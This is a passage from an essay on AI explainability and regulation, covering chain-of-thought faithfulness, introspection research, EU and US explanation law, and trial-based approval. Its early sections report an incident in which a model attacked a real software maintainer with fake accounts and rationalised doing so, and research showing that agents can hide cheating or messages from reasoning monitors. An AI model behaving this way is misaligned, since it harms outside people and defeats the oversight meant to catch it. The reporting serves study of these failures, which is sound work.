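These choices also make it hard to tell whether models have improved. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. But Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the supplier may have updated the model between the studies. A rate from one of these studies is hard to interpret without the wording of the hints and the instructions to the judge.

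Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a reference to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one answer, which doesn't require them to say what influenced it.

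Models also produce unfaithful reasoning without artificially planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, and yes again when asked whether B is longer than A. If it gives a different argument each time, something other than those arguments probably produced the answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

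### A model whose judgement and conduct diverged

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among the 43 that used its model Claude Mythos 5. In the worst one, the model tried to get malicious code into an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

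During the run, the model referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, the institute's researchers did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test. If the model had simply misunderstood its situation, better information should have stopped it.

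*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* describes how the institute tested this by replaying the scenario. On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The investigators took the summary from just before the harmful step and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. From each version, they either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

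With about four additions, the model usually answered correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but its conduct did not change. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. When the investigators also added a section telling it not to attack, it stopped in most runs but went ahead in 3 of 25.

So neither a lack of information nor the misleading words in the model's own summary explain the attack. When the investigators asked in the replay whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was part of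 the exercise.

All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Less capable Claude models gave fewer such reasons, so lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The investigators call this motivated reasoning. Such reasoning could defeat a monitor that reads the chain of thought, because the text presents the attack as harmless. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* notes that Anthropic had reached the same view of a separate incident, in which its own monitor would probably have missed the same model's behaviour.

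The replay did not establish where this tendency came from. The investigators suspect that training favoured reasoning that let a model finish its task, but they had no detailed information about the training. They also relied on the model's own answers and chain of thought, which they could not verify. The results also depended on how the questions were worded. Six of seven models frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that a real person would be harmed. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their conduct.

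### Whether models can report their internal states

Asking a model about its reasons is most useful if it has some access to its own internal states. To test for that access, researchers need to know what the correct report would be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey met this requirement by steering the model, which means adding the pattern that represents a concept to its internal states. Lindsey did this during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

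Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none. When it succeeded, it could report the injected thought before writing anything related to the concept, so it had not inferred the concept from its own text.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. It usually replied that the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model's answer therefore depended on its internal state, but the reason it gave was false.

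Kadavath and colleagues, in work that Young cites, found that language models can also predict, to some extent, whether they will answer a question correctly. This is useful, but a model could do it by learning which kinds of question are hard, without observing anything about itself.

In the 2026 AISI work, investigators compared what a model wrote unprompted with what it answered when asked. In 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July incident, Mythos 5's chain of thought mentioned the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) in only 2% of samples. When the investigators asked afterwards what the evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified it as at least partly an alignment test. The text alone cannot show whether the model had represented this all along without writing it down or inferred it only when asked.

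### When written reasoning is still informative

Despite these doubts, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* calls the chain of thought crucial to understanding the incident. In the same simulated scenarios, neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider, but their reasoning differed. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. Those stated reasons might be unfaithful, but they give testers a reason to check what GPT-5.5 does when the obstacles are gone.

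A model's written reasoning doesn't have to be a complete account to be useful for monitoring. Young credits Baker and colleagues with distinguishing text that perfectly mirrors the computation from text that only correlates with behaviour relevant to safety. Monitoring requires only the correlation, so it can be useful even if a model leaves out a professor's opinion, provided that the model tends to write down a plan to do damage.

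There is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to reflect its actual computation on hard tasks. If a task takes more successive steps than the model's layers can perform, the model has to store intermediate results, and it can only return them to the first layer through the text it writes. A model can add 36 and 59 within its layers, so it can do the sum one way and describe it another, but planning an attack over hundreds of actions takes too many steps to do without writing out intermediate results.

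The hint experiments test a much easier case, because copying an answer from a hint takes no working out. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR made this objection in 2025. They gave models clues that took real work to decode, and the models almost always wrote out that work when they used the clue. This is probably the best reply to the low rates that Chen and colleagues reported, but it applies better to the laborious parts of a plan than to the simple ones. Deciding that a target is simulated takes one sentence or none, and much depended on that decision in the AISI incident.

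The argument also assumes that the reasoning stays readable. Roger and Greenblatt, whom Young cites, showed that language models can hide information in reasoning text that looks innocent to a human reader. Training can encourage concealment too. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor model that read an agent's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the agent's actions. But when they trained the agent to avoid reasoning that the monitor would flag, it learned to keep cheating without writing about it. Developers who want to rely on chains of thought therefore have to avoid training models not to express reasoning the developers dislike.

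Finally, the reader needs the full reasoning. Companies often show outsiders only a summary, which is also written by a model and may omit the sentence that matters. AISI had only summaries for most of its runs with Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5, so it reran all 100 scenarios with access to the full reasoning and used those runs to study how the models reasoned.

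## Why the problem limits regulators who rely on technical expertise

AISI could look beyond the summaries because the full reasoning existed and someone could provide it. Most technical regulation also relies on knowledge that someone has and can share. Officials rarely know as much about a product as its makers, so they learn from them by hiring engineers, ordering companies to disclose documents, or consulting the industry before writing a rule.

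Relying on technical expertise works well for cars. If a car hits a wall at speed *v* and its front crumples by a distance *d*, its average deceleration is *v*²/(2*d*). At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car that crumples by 0.6 metres slows down at about 19 times the acceleration of gravity. If it crumples by 0.8 metres, the figure is about 14. Engineers can therefore tell an official, before anyone builds the car, roughly how much another 20 centimetres of crumpling would help the people inside.

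The argument that AI is different has four steps:

1. To write or enforce a technical rule, a regulator needs to know how changes in a product change the harm it does.
2. Hiring, disclosure and consultation give the regulator knowledge that somebody already has.
3. With a large trained model, nobody has much of this knowledge, including the developer.
4. So a regulator could learn everything the developer knows and still be unable to do the jobs that depend on the missing part.

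Disclosure ends secrecy, and hiring experts makes up for a regulator's lack of skill, but neither removes the opacity that comes from machine learning itself. Developers face this opacity too, though they know a good deal about how they trained a model and how well it performs on average. The problem therefore limits regulators only in tasks that require more than this knowledge.

Tutt describes a case in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had the relevant knowledge but lacked the power to act on it in time. In 1937 a manufacturer in Tennessee mixed a medicine with diethylene glycol, which the FDA already knew was a deadly poison, and more than a hundred people died, most of them children. The FDA could not review new drugs before they went on sale until Congress gave it that power the following year.

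Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe the problem with AI as a gap between what designers intend and how their systems behave. (Clark works for Anthropic.) In a combustion engine, a spark ignites fuel, the pressure moves a piston and the piston turns the wheels, all as the designer planned. Some trained models are nearly as easy to follow. A model that predicts loan repayment from age, gender and credit score might have only three coefficients and a constant, and an official who disliked the effect of one coefficient could change it.

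The gap widens when people use AI for problems they cannot solve themselves, because they struggle to check the answers. It also widens because general-purpose models have more uses than any developer can test. Language models have no figure comparable to the strength of steel, which steelmakers can publish and a builder can use to calculate whether a beam will hold, even in a use the steelmaker didn't foresee.

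### Four jobs that become harder

A design standard tells manufacturers how to build something. It works if products built the same way behave the same way, which is roughly true of bridges. But when D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers by the same procedure, some performed better than others on pixelated pictures, and all 50 would have met a standard that prescribed that procedure. Regulators can still make sensible rules about training, such as keeping doctors' ink marks out of pictures of skin lesions, but someone first has to discover that the ink causes a problem.

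Tutt hopes standards could push developers towards explainable designs. Programmers might find the hidden features that make an opaque model effective, then build a transparent one that performs as well. Like Rudin's similar proposal, this is realistic for many loan models but not yet for chatbots.

Tracing a fault is also harder. Suppose a company's hiring program recommends too few women. The cause could be a typo in the code, a skewed set of training examples, discrimination in society that the examples record accurately, or chance. An expert can estimate the role of chance. If half the applicants are women and all are equally qualified, picking 20 people at random would yield five or fewer women only about 2% of the time. The expert can also search the code for mistakes and count the women in the training data. But finding a skew in the data does not prove that it caused these recommendations.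 To show that, someone would have to work out how the model used the data, or retrain it on corrected data and compare the results. Retraining is cheap for a small model and extremely expensive for a large one.

The cause of a harm matters because different people may be responsible for it. Tutt imagines one company that writes an algorithm, another that sells training data, and a third that sells a service in which a person confirms each decision. Blame is hard to divide if nobody can tell which contribution led to the harm.

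Officials may not know whether there was a fault. A self-driving car might cause a collision to avoid a worse one, or because it failed to detect an obstacle, and crash investigators would want to know which. If programmers wrote a rule for choosing the lesser harm, investigators can check whether the car applied it, but if the behaviour came from training, there may be no such rule to find. Similarly, a trading algorithm that loses money may have relied on a real pattern and been unlucky, or it may have relied on noise. Officials would need the results of thousands of trades, not just one, to tell the difference.

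The last job is judging whether a repair will hold. A programmer who corrects a line of ordinary code can often say which cases the change affects. Developers usually repair a trained model by training it further, which alters many parameters at once. Tutt notes that Watson's programmers had no ready-made way to teach it not to repeat its mistake about Toronto. A repair can also hide the fault. An agent at OpenAI learned to keep its cheating out of its written reasoning, so an inspector who checked only that reasoning would have approved the repair.

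### Explanations that officials owe one another

Public authorities regulate models and also use them, for example in decisions about detention before trial, child welfare and tax audits. Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (2019) divides the people behind such decisions into three groups. Agenda setters, who include legislators and ultimately the public, choose the goals. Rulemakers turn the goals into criteria, and adjudicators apply the criteria to individual cases.

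Regulators and the judges who review their rules depend on explanations from one another. A US agency that proposes a rule normally has to publish its reasons and respond to major criticisms. A judge who knows little about the subject can then check whether the agency considered the evidence and whether its reasoning is consistent. Writing the reasons down also helps the agency notice its own mistakes.

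If the agency uses an opaque model, it can still explain a great deal:

- which parts of the decision it has automated;
- what the model is supposed to predict, and which recorded outcome stands in for that;
- which facts about a person the model takes into account;
- how adjudicators should combine the model's output with other information;
- where the training data came from, and how the model did in tests.

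Explanations of what data a system uses can expose serious problems. For example, a judge may want to know how likely a defendant is to commit a serious crime if released, but the available data may record arrests for any crime. A legislator can object to treating those arrests as a substitute for serious crimes without knowing anything about neural networks.

The agency can't explain how the model gets from the facts to the score, so nobody can read the rule and look for cases it would handle badly. Strandburg gives the example of pneumonia models that treated asthma patients as low-risk. The doctors and data scientists could in principle have foreseen this mistake, but they noticed it only in the readable model. The researchers also warned that their neural networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that the readable model would not have revealed.

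Adjudicators have a related difficulty. A court can apply a fixed limit on alcohol in a driver's blood without knowing how anyone arrived at the number. But US judges may depart from the federal sentencing guidelines, and to do so sensibly they need to know the basis for the recommended sentence. Likewise, a judge who wants to be lenient because a defendant is young needs to know whether, and how much, the defendant's age has already affected the risk score.

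Strandburg also considers the reply that human officials are black boxes too. The law requires officials to give reasons because nobody can see into their minds. The reasons need not describe how an official thought, but they give other people something to check and criticise. On this view, an agency that uses a model still owes the public a justification for relying on it, even if it cannot explain every score.

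Expertise can solve part of this problem. Data scientists often know little about the field in which an agency will use their model, and the agency's staff often know little about machine learning. Many agencies also buy models from contractors under confidentiality agreements, which make it harder for the two groups to talk. Strandburg suggests that large agencies hire their own data scientists and that small ones share them. This should prevent many mistakes, such as a contractor choosing the wrong outcome to predict, but it would not show either group what the model does with an unusual case.

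### What experts can check

In *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) separated the shortage of experts from the limits of what experts know. They assumed that there were enough qualified people to inspect every system, then asked what those people could verify. They used two checklists for public bodies that buy AI: Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*. They sorted the technical requirements into seven areas and judged each from the research literature, without testing real inspectors.

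| Area | What experts could already do | What needed new methods | What AI experts could not settle alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Find outliers, wrong labels and under-represented groups | Say how a flaw in the data will affect results | Which biases matter, and what counts as consent |
| Monitoring in use | Track a chosen measure and flag unusual values | Tell important changes from harmless ones | How much change is acceptable |
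| Explaining the whole model | Build readable models for simple data, and partly explain neural networks | Let people explore a large model at several levels of detail | What information to release, and to whom |
| Explaining one decision | Find the smallest change that reverses it, given a measure of distance | Choose that measure, and explain decisions about images or text | What makes an explanation meaningful |
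| Choosing the objective | Break some tasks into parts and balance several goals | Measure how well an objective matches a policy goal | What the policy goal should be |
| Privacy | Train models with mathematical limits on what they reveal about individuals | Make such models more accurate, and protect privacy in models that generate text or images | Which definition of privacy to use, and how strictly |
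| People working with AI | Flag uncertain cases for a person to check | Prevent over-reliance, and hand over control in time | Which people to involve, and when |

Shen and colleagues concluded that experts had "only some of the tools" they needed. They last revised their paper in 2024, so parts of it are out of date, such as those on tracing the computation inside language models.

Only two of the seven areas are about explanation, but the same lack of knowledge affects others. Engineers can work out how a slightly inaccurate distance sensor will affect a robot's planned route. But if the people who labelled a set of traffic photographs often disagreed, an inspector can measure the disagreement but can't say how it will affect a car trained on the photographs. The inspector lacks the kind of knowledge that engineers have about how cars crumple.

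Other gaps have little to do with explainability. If developers define safe driving as always giving way, and the car never manages to turn at a busy junction, everyone can see why. The hard part is expressing "drive safely" as a formula. The questions in the last column are mostly about values or law, so officials would still have to answer them even if they understood the model perfectly.

### Two plans for bringing in more expertise

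Tutt proposes a US federal agency for algorithms, modelled on the FDA. It would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, from "white box" programs that follow fixed instructions to "black box" ones that are difficult or impossible to predict or explain. Further categories would cover systems that are as intelligent as people or can improve themselves. The agency would leave most algorithms unregulated. For the dangerous ones, it could set standards, require disclosure and refuse approval until the maker showed they were safe. It could also limit their use, for example by approving a driving system only for highways.

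Tutt wants one agency because the same algorithm might someday both drive a car and fly an aeroplane, and because a single employer could attract better experts than fifty states or ten separate agencies. Hiring better experts addresses the shortage of skill, but he doesn't expect them to understand everything they approve, which is partly why he chose a drug regulator as the model.

The agency could therefore use several of its powers even without an explanation of how an algorithm works. For example, one of Tutt's sample standards would require 95% confidence that a hiring algorithm does not under-represent any protected group by more than 20% among the applicants it favours. The agency could check this by counting applicants in each group. It would have much more trouble applying his proposed design standards, or his rules for dividing liability between programmers, distributors and users,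 wherever these depend on knowing what caused a failure.

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can write technical requirements for AI quickly enough. But if governments leave the details to industry bodies, private companies end up deciding how to weigh efficiency against fairness or safety, which should be up to people who answer to voters. Their solution is a regulatory market:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low rate of accidents.
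2. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve this outcome, and it audits them.
3. It requires companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator.
4. The private regulators compete, which gives them a reason to invest in better methods.

A private regulator of banks might build machine-learning tools to sample each bank's transactions automatically. It could also get licences in several countries and spread the cost.

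This plan answers the argument better than hiring or disclosure does, because it pays people to discover things nobody knows yet. A firm that found a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour inside a model could sell it to every developer. But firms might never find one, and in the meantime private regulators would face the same opaque models as public regulators.

The plan also requires the government to tell good regulators from bad ones. That is feasible for fraud, which is common enough to count. If the harm is a disaster that might happen once in twenty years, careful and careless regulators may have identical records for a long time, and companies would have reason to choose whichever was cheaper. Hadfield and Clark propose rules to protect the integrity of the market and accept that the market will not suit every circumstance, and rare disasters seem to be the hardest case for it.

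### Whether inscrutability is an excuse

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), the computer scientist Joshua Kroll rejects the idea that some systems are beyond understanding. He argues that people who call a system inscrutable focus on its machinery and overlook the people responsible for it. Somebody built it for a purpose and decided that it was good enough to use. Officials can ask who set the requirements, which alternatives they rejected and why, and how they know the system meets the requirements. Officials can also compare the system's inputs with its outputs and with what happened afterwards.

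Kroll thinks AI developers should follow the example of safety-critical engineering. Aircraft designers start from properties that must always hold, such as that moving a control moves the corresponding part of the wing or tail. They may then fit several actuators in case one fails. They set out their evidence in an assurance case, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert. In Kroll's view, a developer who applies a learning algorithm to data without considering what the result should capture has committed malpractice, and should not be able to offer the system's mysteriousness as an excuse.

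This reply is strong when regulators are judging the developer's conduct. An official doesn't need to understand a model's parameters to find that a company never tested its hiring program on women. Regulators can also set standards for how developers plan, document and test a system, even if they can't prescribe what the trained model should look like inside.

The reply is weaker when an official needs to know what the model has learned. Kroll gives the example of a credit model that relies on how well borrowers dress. Good clothes may go with a high income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject the model. The reviewer will see the problem if clothing is a listed input, but will have to discover it if the model receives video interviews. An assurance case has a similar gap. The aircraft designer can explain why a second actuator will work when the first one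 fails, but the developer of a language model can't explain why it will refuse a dangerous request that nobody has tried. The developer would have to rely mainly on tests.

Examining outcomes can sometimes show whether a problem is an error or a consequence of the design. The news organisation ProPublica found that the court tool COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Kroll explains that this disparity follows mathematically from the difference in arrest rates between the groups and the designers' aim that a given score should mean the same risk for everyone. Under such a design, for example, 60% of the people rated high-risk in each group might later be rearrested, along with 20% of those rated low-risk.

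| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high-risk, out of 1,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Rated high-risk but not rearrested | 200 | 80 |
| Rated low-risk and not rearrested | 400 | 640 |
| Share of those not rearrested whom the tool wrongly rated high-risk | 33% | 11% |

A "high-risk" rating means the same thing in each group, yet people in group A who are not rearrested are three times as likely to have received one as their counterparts in group B. Officials can understand why without examining the model's internals. They can then debate whether the designers chose the right kind of fairness, which is a policy question.

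Kroll concedes that it is generally hard to understand how trained models work, that audits may not reveal a system's mechanism, and that researchers have not settled how to test machine-learning systems from the inside. His reply therefore does little to help an official trace a single harmful output to its cause or judge whether a fix will keep working. It also applies best to systems with a definite purpose, and the developers of a general-purpose chatbot can't list in advance everything it should do.

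Cofone and Strandburg are suspicious of claims of opacity for a different reason. They see what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone acts on another's behalf but has interests of their own and is hard to supervise. The agents are the companies and public bodies that make decisions with algorithms, and the principal is the public. An agent may say that secrecy protects a valuable invention, or that applicants would cheat if they knew the rules, when it wants to hide bias or carelessness. It may exaggerate technical opacity for the same reason.

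They propose that regulators start with error rates. A lender, for example, would report how often it wrongly refused or wrongly accepted people in each social group. If the rates differed greatly between groups, or if one type of error were much more common than the other, the lender would have to disclose more unless it could show why it shouldn't. This first step has few drawbacks, because error rates reveal no trade secrets and give applicants nothing to exploit.

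Where a readable model would do almost as well as an opaque one, opacity is a choice, and the regulator can insist on the readable model or at least make the lender justify refusing it. Officials could then do four things that are difficult with an opaque model: read the rule, find the part that caused a bad decision, ask whether anyone intended it, and see what a correction would change. Many of the systems that decide on loans and public benefits could probably be replaced by readable models in this way.

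Developers cannot yet fully explain what language models do. Cofone and Strandburg say that their framework also covers these models, and regulators can demand information about a model's objectives and training data. Such disclosures may show that a company cut corners, but they are less likely to show why the model gave a particular harmful answer, because the company may not know.

### Designing and reading tests

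When officials cannot get an explanation, they have to rely more on tests, which also require expertise. Even the error rates that Cofone and Strandburg want are harder to obtain than they look. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. An experienced statistician would notice this and might ask the lender to accept a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse.

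Knowledge of the field where a model is used can be as useful as knowledge of machine learning. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could test a model without seeing inside it. The doctor could give it pairs of records that differ only in whether the patient has asthma, and check whether it predicts a lower risk for the patient with asthma. This test would have exposed the fault in the pneumonia networks if somebody had thought to run it.

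Experts also know how averages can mislead. A model that is right on 95% of 900 easy cases and 50% of 100 hard ones scores 90.5% overall, but that score offers little reassurance if the hard cases are the ones that matter. Shen and colleagues recommend that developers test on several independent datasets, include enough hard cases, and report results separately by difficulty and by similarity to the training data.

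Monitoring a system in use requires similar judgement. If an inspector tracks 100 independent measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, at least one false alarm will occur on about 63% of days. The inspector will have little time for real problems if they investigate every alarm, but may miss something important if they raise the alarm thresholds. Shen and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, but someone who understands it will at least choose the measures carefully.

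Skilled investigators can also run experiments after something has gone wrong. AISI replayed the July 2026 incident and ruled out a simple misunderstanding, even though nobody had explained the model's parameters. But the investigators could not say which change to the training would prevent such attacks.

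## What laws can require when full explanations are unavailable

Lawmakers can require companies to explain their systems' decisions, even if only partially, or they can write rules that don't depend on explanations. The first approach is older and mostly covers decisions about individuals, such as refusals of credit.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that it does.

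The case concerned a woman in Austria, whom the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, but the company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more than it already had. It had told CK little more than her score and that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". The score suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

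An expert appointed by the Vienna court said CK would need her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had produced with the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the company's explanation.

The Court of Justice took a different approach:

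- The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form.
- A complex formula is not enough by itself, and neither is a detailed description of every step.
- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- A national court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result.
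- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not exclude such information as a general rule.

A developer who hands over a network's parameters would therefore fail to comply, even though the parameters are complete. The fourth point closely matches a counterfactual explanation, in which a program searches for a small change that would reverse the decision.

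Under the points-based score, the lender can truthfully tell the loan applicant with four years in a job and two missed payments that one fewer missed payment would have led to approval. A lender using a neural network can look for the same kind of answer without anyone understanding the network. If the network uses 100 facts about each applicant, each with ten possible values, trying every change to one or two facts takes about 400,000 runs, which is easy for a computer. An inspector can check the answer by running the altered application again.

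But several changes might reverse the refusal, and the lender has some freedom to report the least embarrassing one. If a different postcode would also have led to approval, a letter that mentions only the missed payment is true but leaves out something important. Describing the principles that the network applied is harder than finding one change, since methods such as LIME and SHAP can give conflicting reasons for the same decision. A lender that needs to be sure of its explanation would do better to use a model whose workings people can follow directly.

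The right is also limited to fully automated decisions. Lenders cannot easily avoid it by buying a score. Arthur Cox's *How Much Information Needs to Be Provided to Data Subjects* describes an earlier ruling, SCHUFA, under which producing a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. But if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the applicant may have no right to this explanation.

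### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of those mixed decisions. It gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the Act classes the system as high-risk, as it does most systems for judging creditworthiness, and the decision significantly affects the person. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, but only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

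Our applicant could ask the bank whether the officer treated the score as decisive or as one consideration among several. The bank can answer from its own procedures, however opaque the model is. If the officer just followed the score, the bank will find it harder to give the "main elements" of the decision, because it then has to explain the model.

If the bank bought the model, it also depends on what the supplier tells it. Article 13 requires suppliers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for customers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover accuracy, known limits and foreseeable risks. Some items are required only where appropriate, such as performance for particular groups, or "where applicable", such as the system's ability to help explain its own output. A supplier can provide most of this from testing and documentation, without tracing the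 computation inside the model.

Neither article helps an applicant much yet. The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Credit scoring is in the earlier group. Article 86 is in a different chapter from Article 13 but depends on the same definition of high-risk systems, so applicants probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

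### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

If the same applicant lived in Ohio, the lender would normally have 30 days to tell them about the refusal. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, the lender must also give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

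The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. The lender in the example gives 20 points per year in a job, subtracts 30 per missed payment and requires 50 to pass. Suppose the average applicant has six years in a job and one missed payment, while those who only just pass average four years and one missed payment.

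| Comparison group | Points lost on time in job | Points lost on missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 30 | Time in job |
| Applicants who just passed | 0 | 30 | Missed payments |

Both letters would be accurate, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what went wrong. Shapley values have the same problem because they also depend on the choice of baseline. Better interpretability research would not remove this problem, since the model here is already completely readable.

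According to the commentary on the American duty, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may be enough to cite "length of employment" without saying how many more years would help. But the lender must give its actual reasons even if their connection with repaying a loan is unclear, so one that refuses applications because they were made at three in the morning would have to say so.

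In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that these duties apply to complex algorithms too, and that failing to understand their own method is no defence. In the first circular, it warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. The bureau has since cut back its guidance, withdrawing 67 documents in May 2025 alone. But circulars only interpret the law, and the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so lenders still need to know the true reasons even if the circulars are withdrawn.

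Lenders should be especially careful with language models. A model given someone's bank statements can write a fluent paragraph explaining why it recommends a refusal, but these explanations often omit what influenced the recommendation. A lender that copies the paragraph into its refusal letter may be giving reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

European and American law thus both put the burden on the lender. They can penalize a lender for using a model it cannot explain, though they cannot make the model explainable. This works well in consumer lending, where a lender can switch to a model it can explain. A company that sells a chatbot has no such alternative, so a similar duty would force it to break the law or withdraw the product.

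### Explaining a decision afterwards and a system beforehand

The lender with 100 facts per applicant needs about 400,000 runs to study changes to one refused application. An official deciding whether to approve the model before anyone uses it would be concerned with every possible application. If each fact can take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ of these, too many to run. The official could test a sample to estimate how often the model makes mistakes, but the sample might miss a small group of people whom the model treats badly.

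Explaining a decision afterwards is easier in other ways too. The investigator knows what happened, so they have to explain only one output and can test the explanation by replaying the decision. An explanation given before approval has to hold for cases that nobody has thought of. Mistakes also matter more before approval, because a wrong account of the whole model could lead an official to approve it for everyone, not just mislead one applicant about a refusal.

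After the Tesla crash in Florida, investigators could explain why the car did not brake for the truck crossing its path. A regulator could have obtained that explanation before the crash only if someone had asked how the car responded to crossing vehicles.

Laws on advance approval therefore rarely require a full explanation of how a product works. Instead, they require other evidence that it will behave well enough. This approach has been used longest in medicine.

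### Approval on trial evidence

A drug company can get a drug approved without explaining how it works, but it has to show that patients who take the drug do better than similar patients who don't. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a large enough difference between them is good evidence that the drug caused it. The trial can therefore substitute for an explanation, at least for patients and doses like those tested.

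Medical software can be tested in a similar way. *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018), by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, reports a trial of a program that checks images for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading them. (Abràmoff founded the company that makes it.) Among the 819 patients whose results the researchers could analyse, the program detected 87.2% of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% set beforehand. These figures measure how often the program was right, so they would mean the same even if nobody could explain how it reached any of its results. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program in April 2018.

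The FDA authorised the program for use with a particular camera. That restriction looks wise, because copies of the eye-disease model that D'Amour and colleagues tested varied more in performance with an unfamiliar camera. When nobody can say which features of a picture a model relies on, it is safest to approve the model only for conditions like those in the trial.

This approach has three requirements that a general-purpose model does not meet. The product needs a definite use, so that testers know which patients to recruit and what counts as success. It also has to stay the same, as a pill's ingredients do, but developers keep changing their models. The FDA lets makers of AI devices submit a plan of future changes and the tests each change must pass, which helps when they can foresee the changes. Finally, the harm has to be common enough to appear in a trial, since a trial that finds no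 harm is weak evidence that rare failures won't occur.

Drug regulators also face the last problem, and they continue to monitor drugs after approval. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after it went on sale, when a trial linked long-term use to heart attacks and strokes. Tutt's proposed drug-style agency for algorithms would have the same weakness, and a rare failure in a widely used model could cause harm much faster than a drug's side effects.

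### Testing before release in the United States

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating an officially voluntary system for testing the most advanced models before release. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, the order sets up a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

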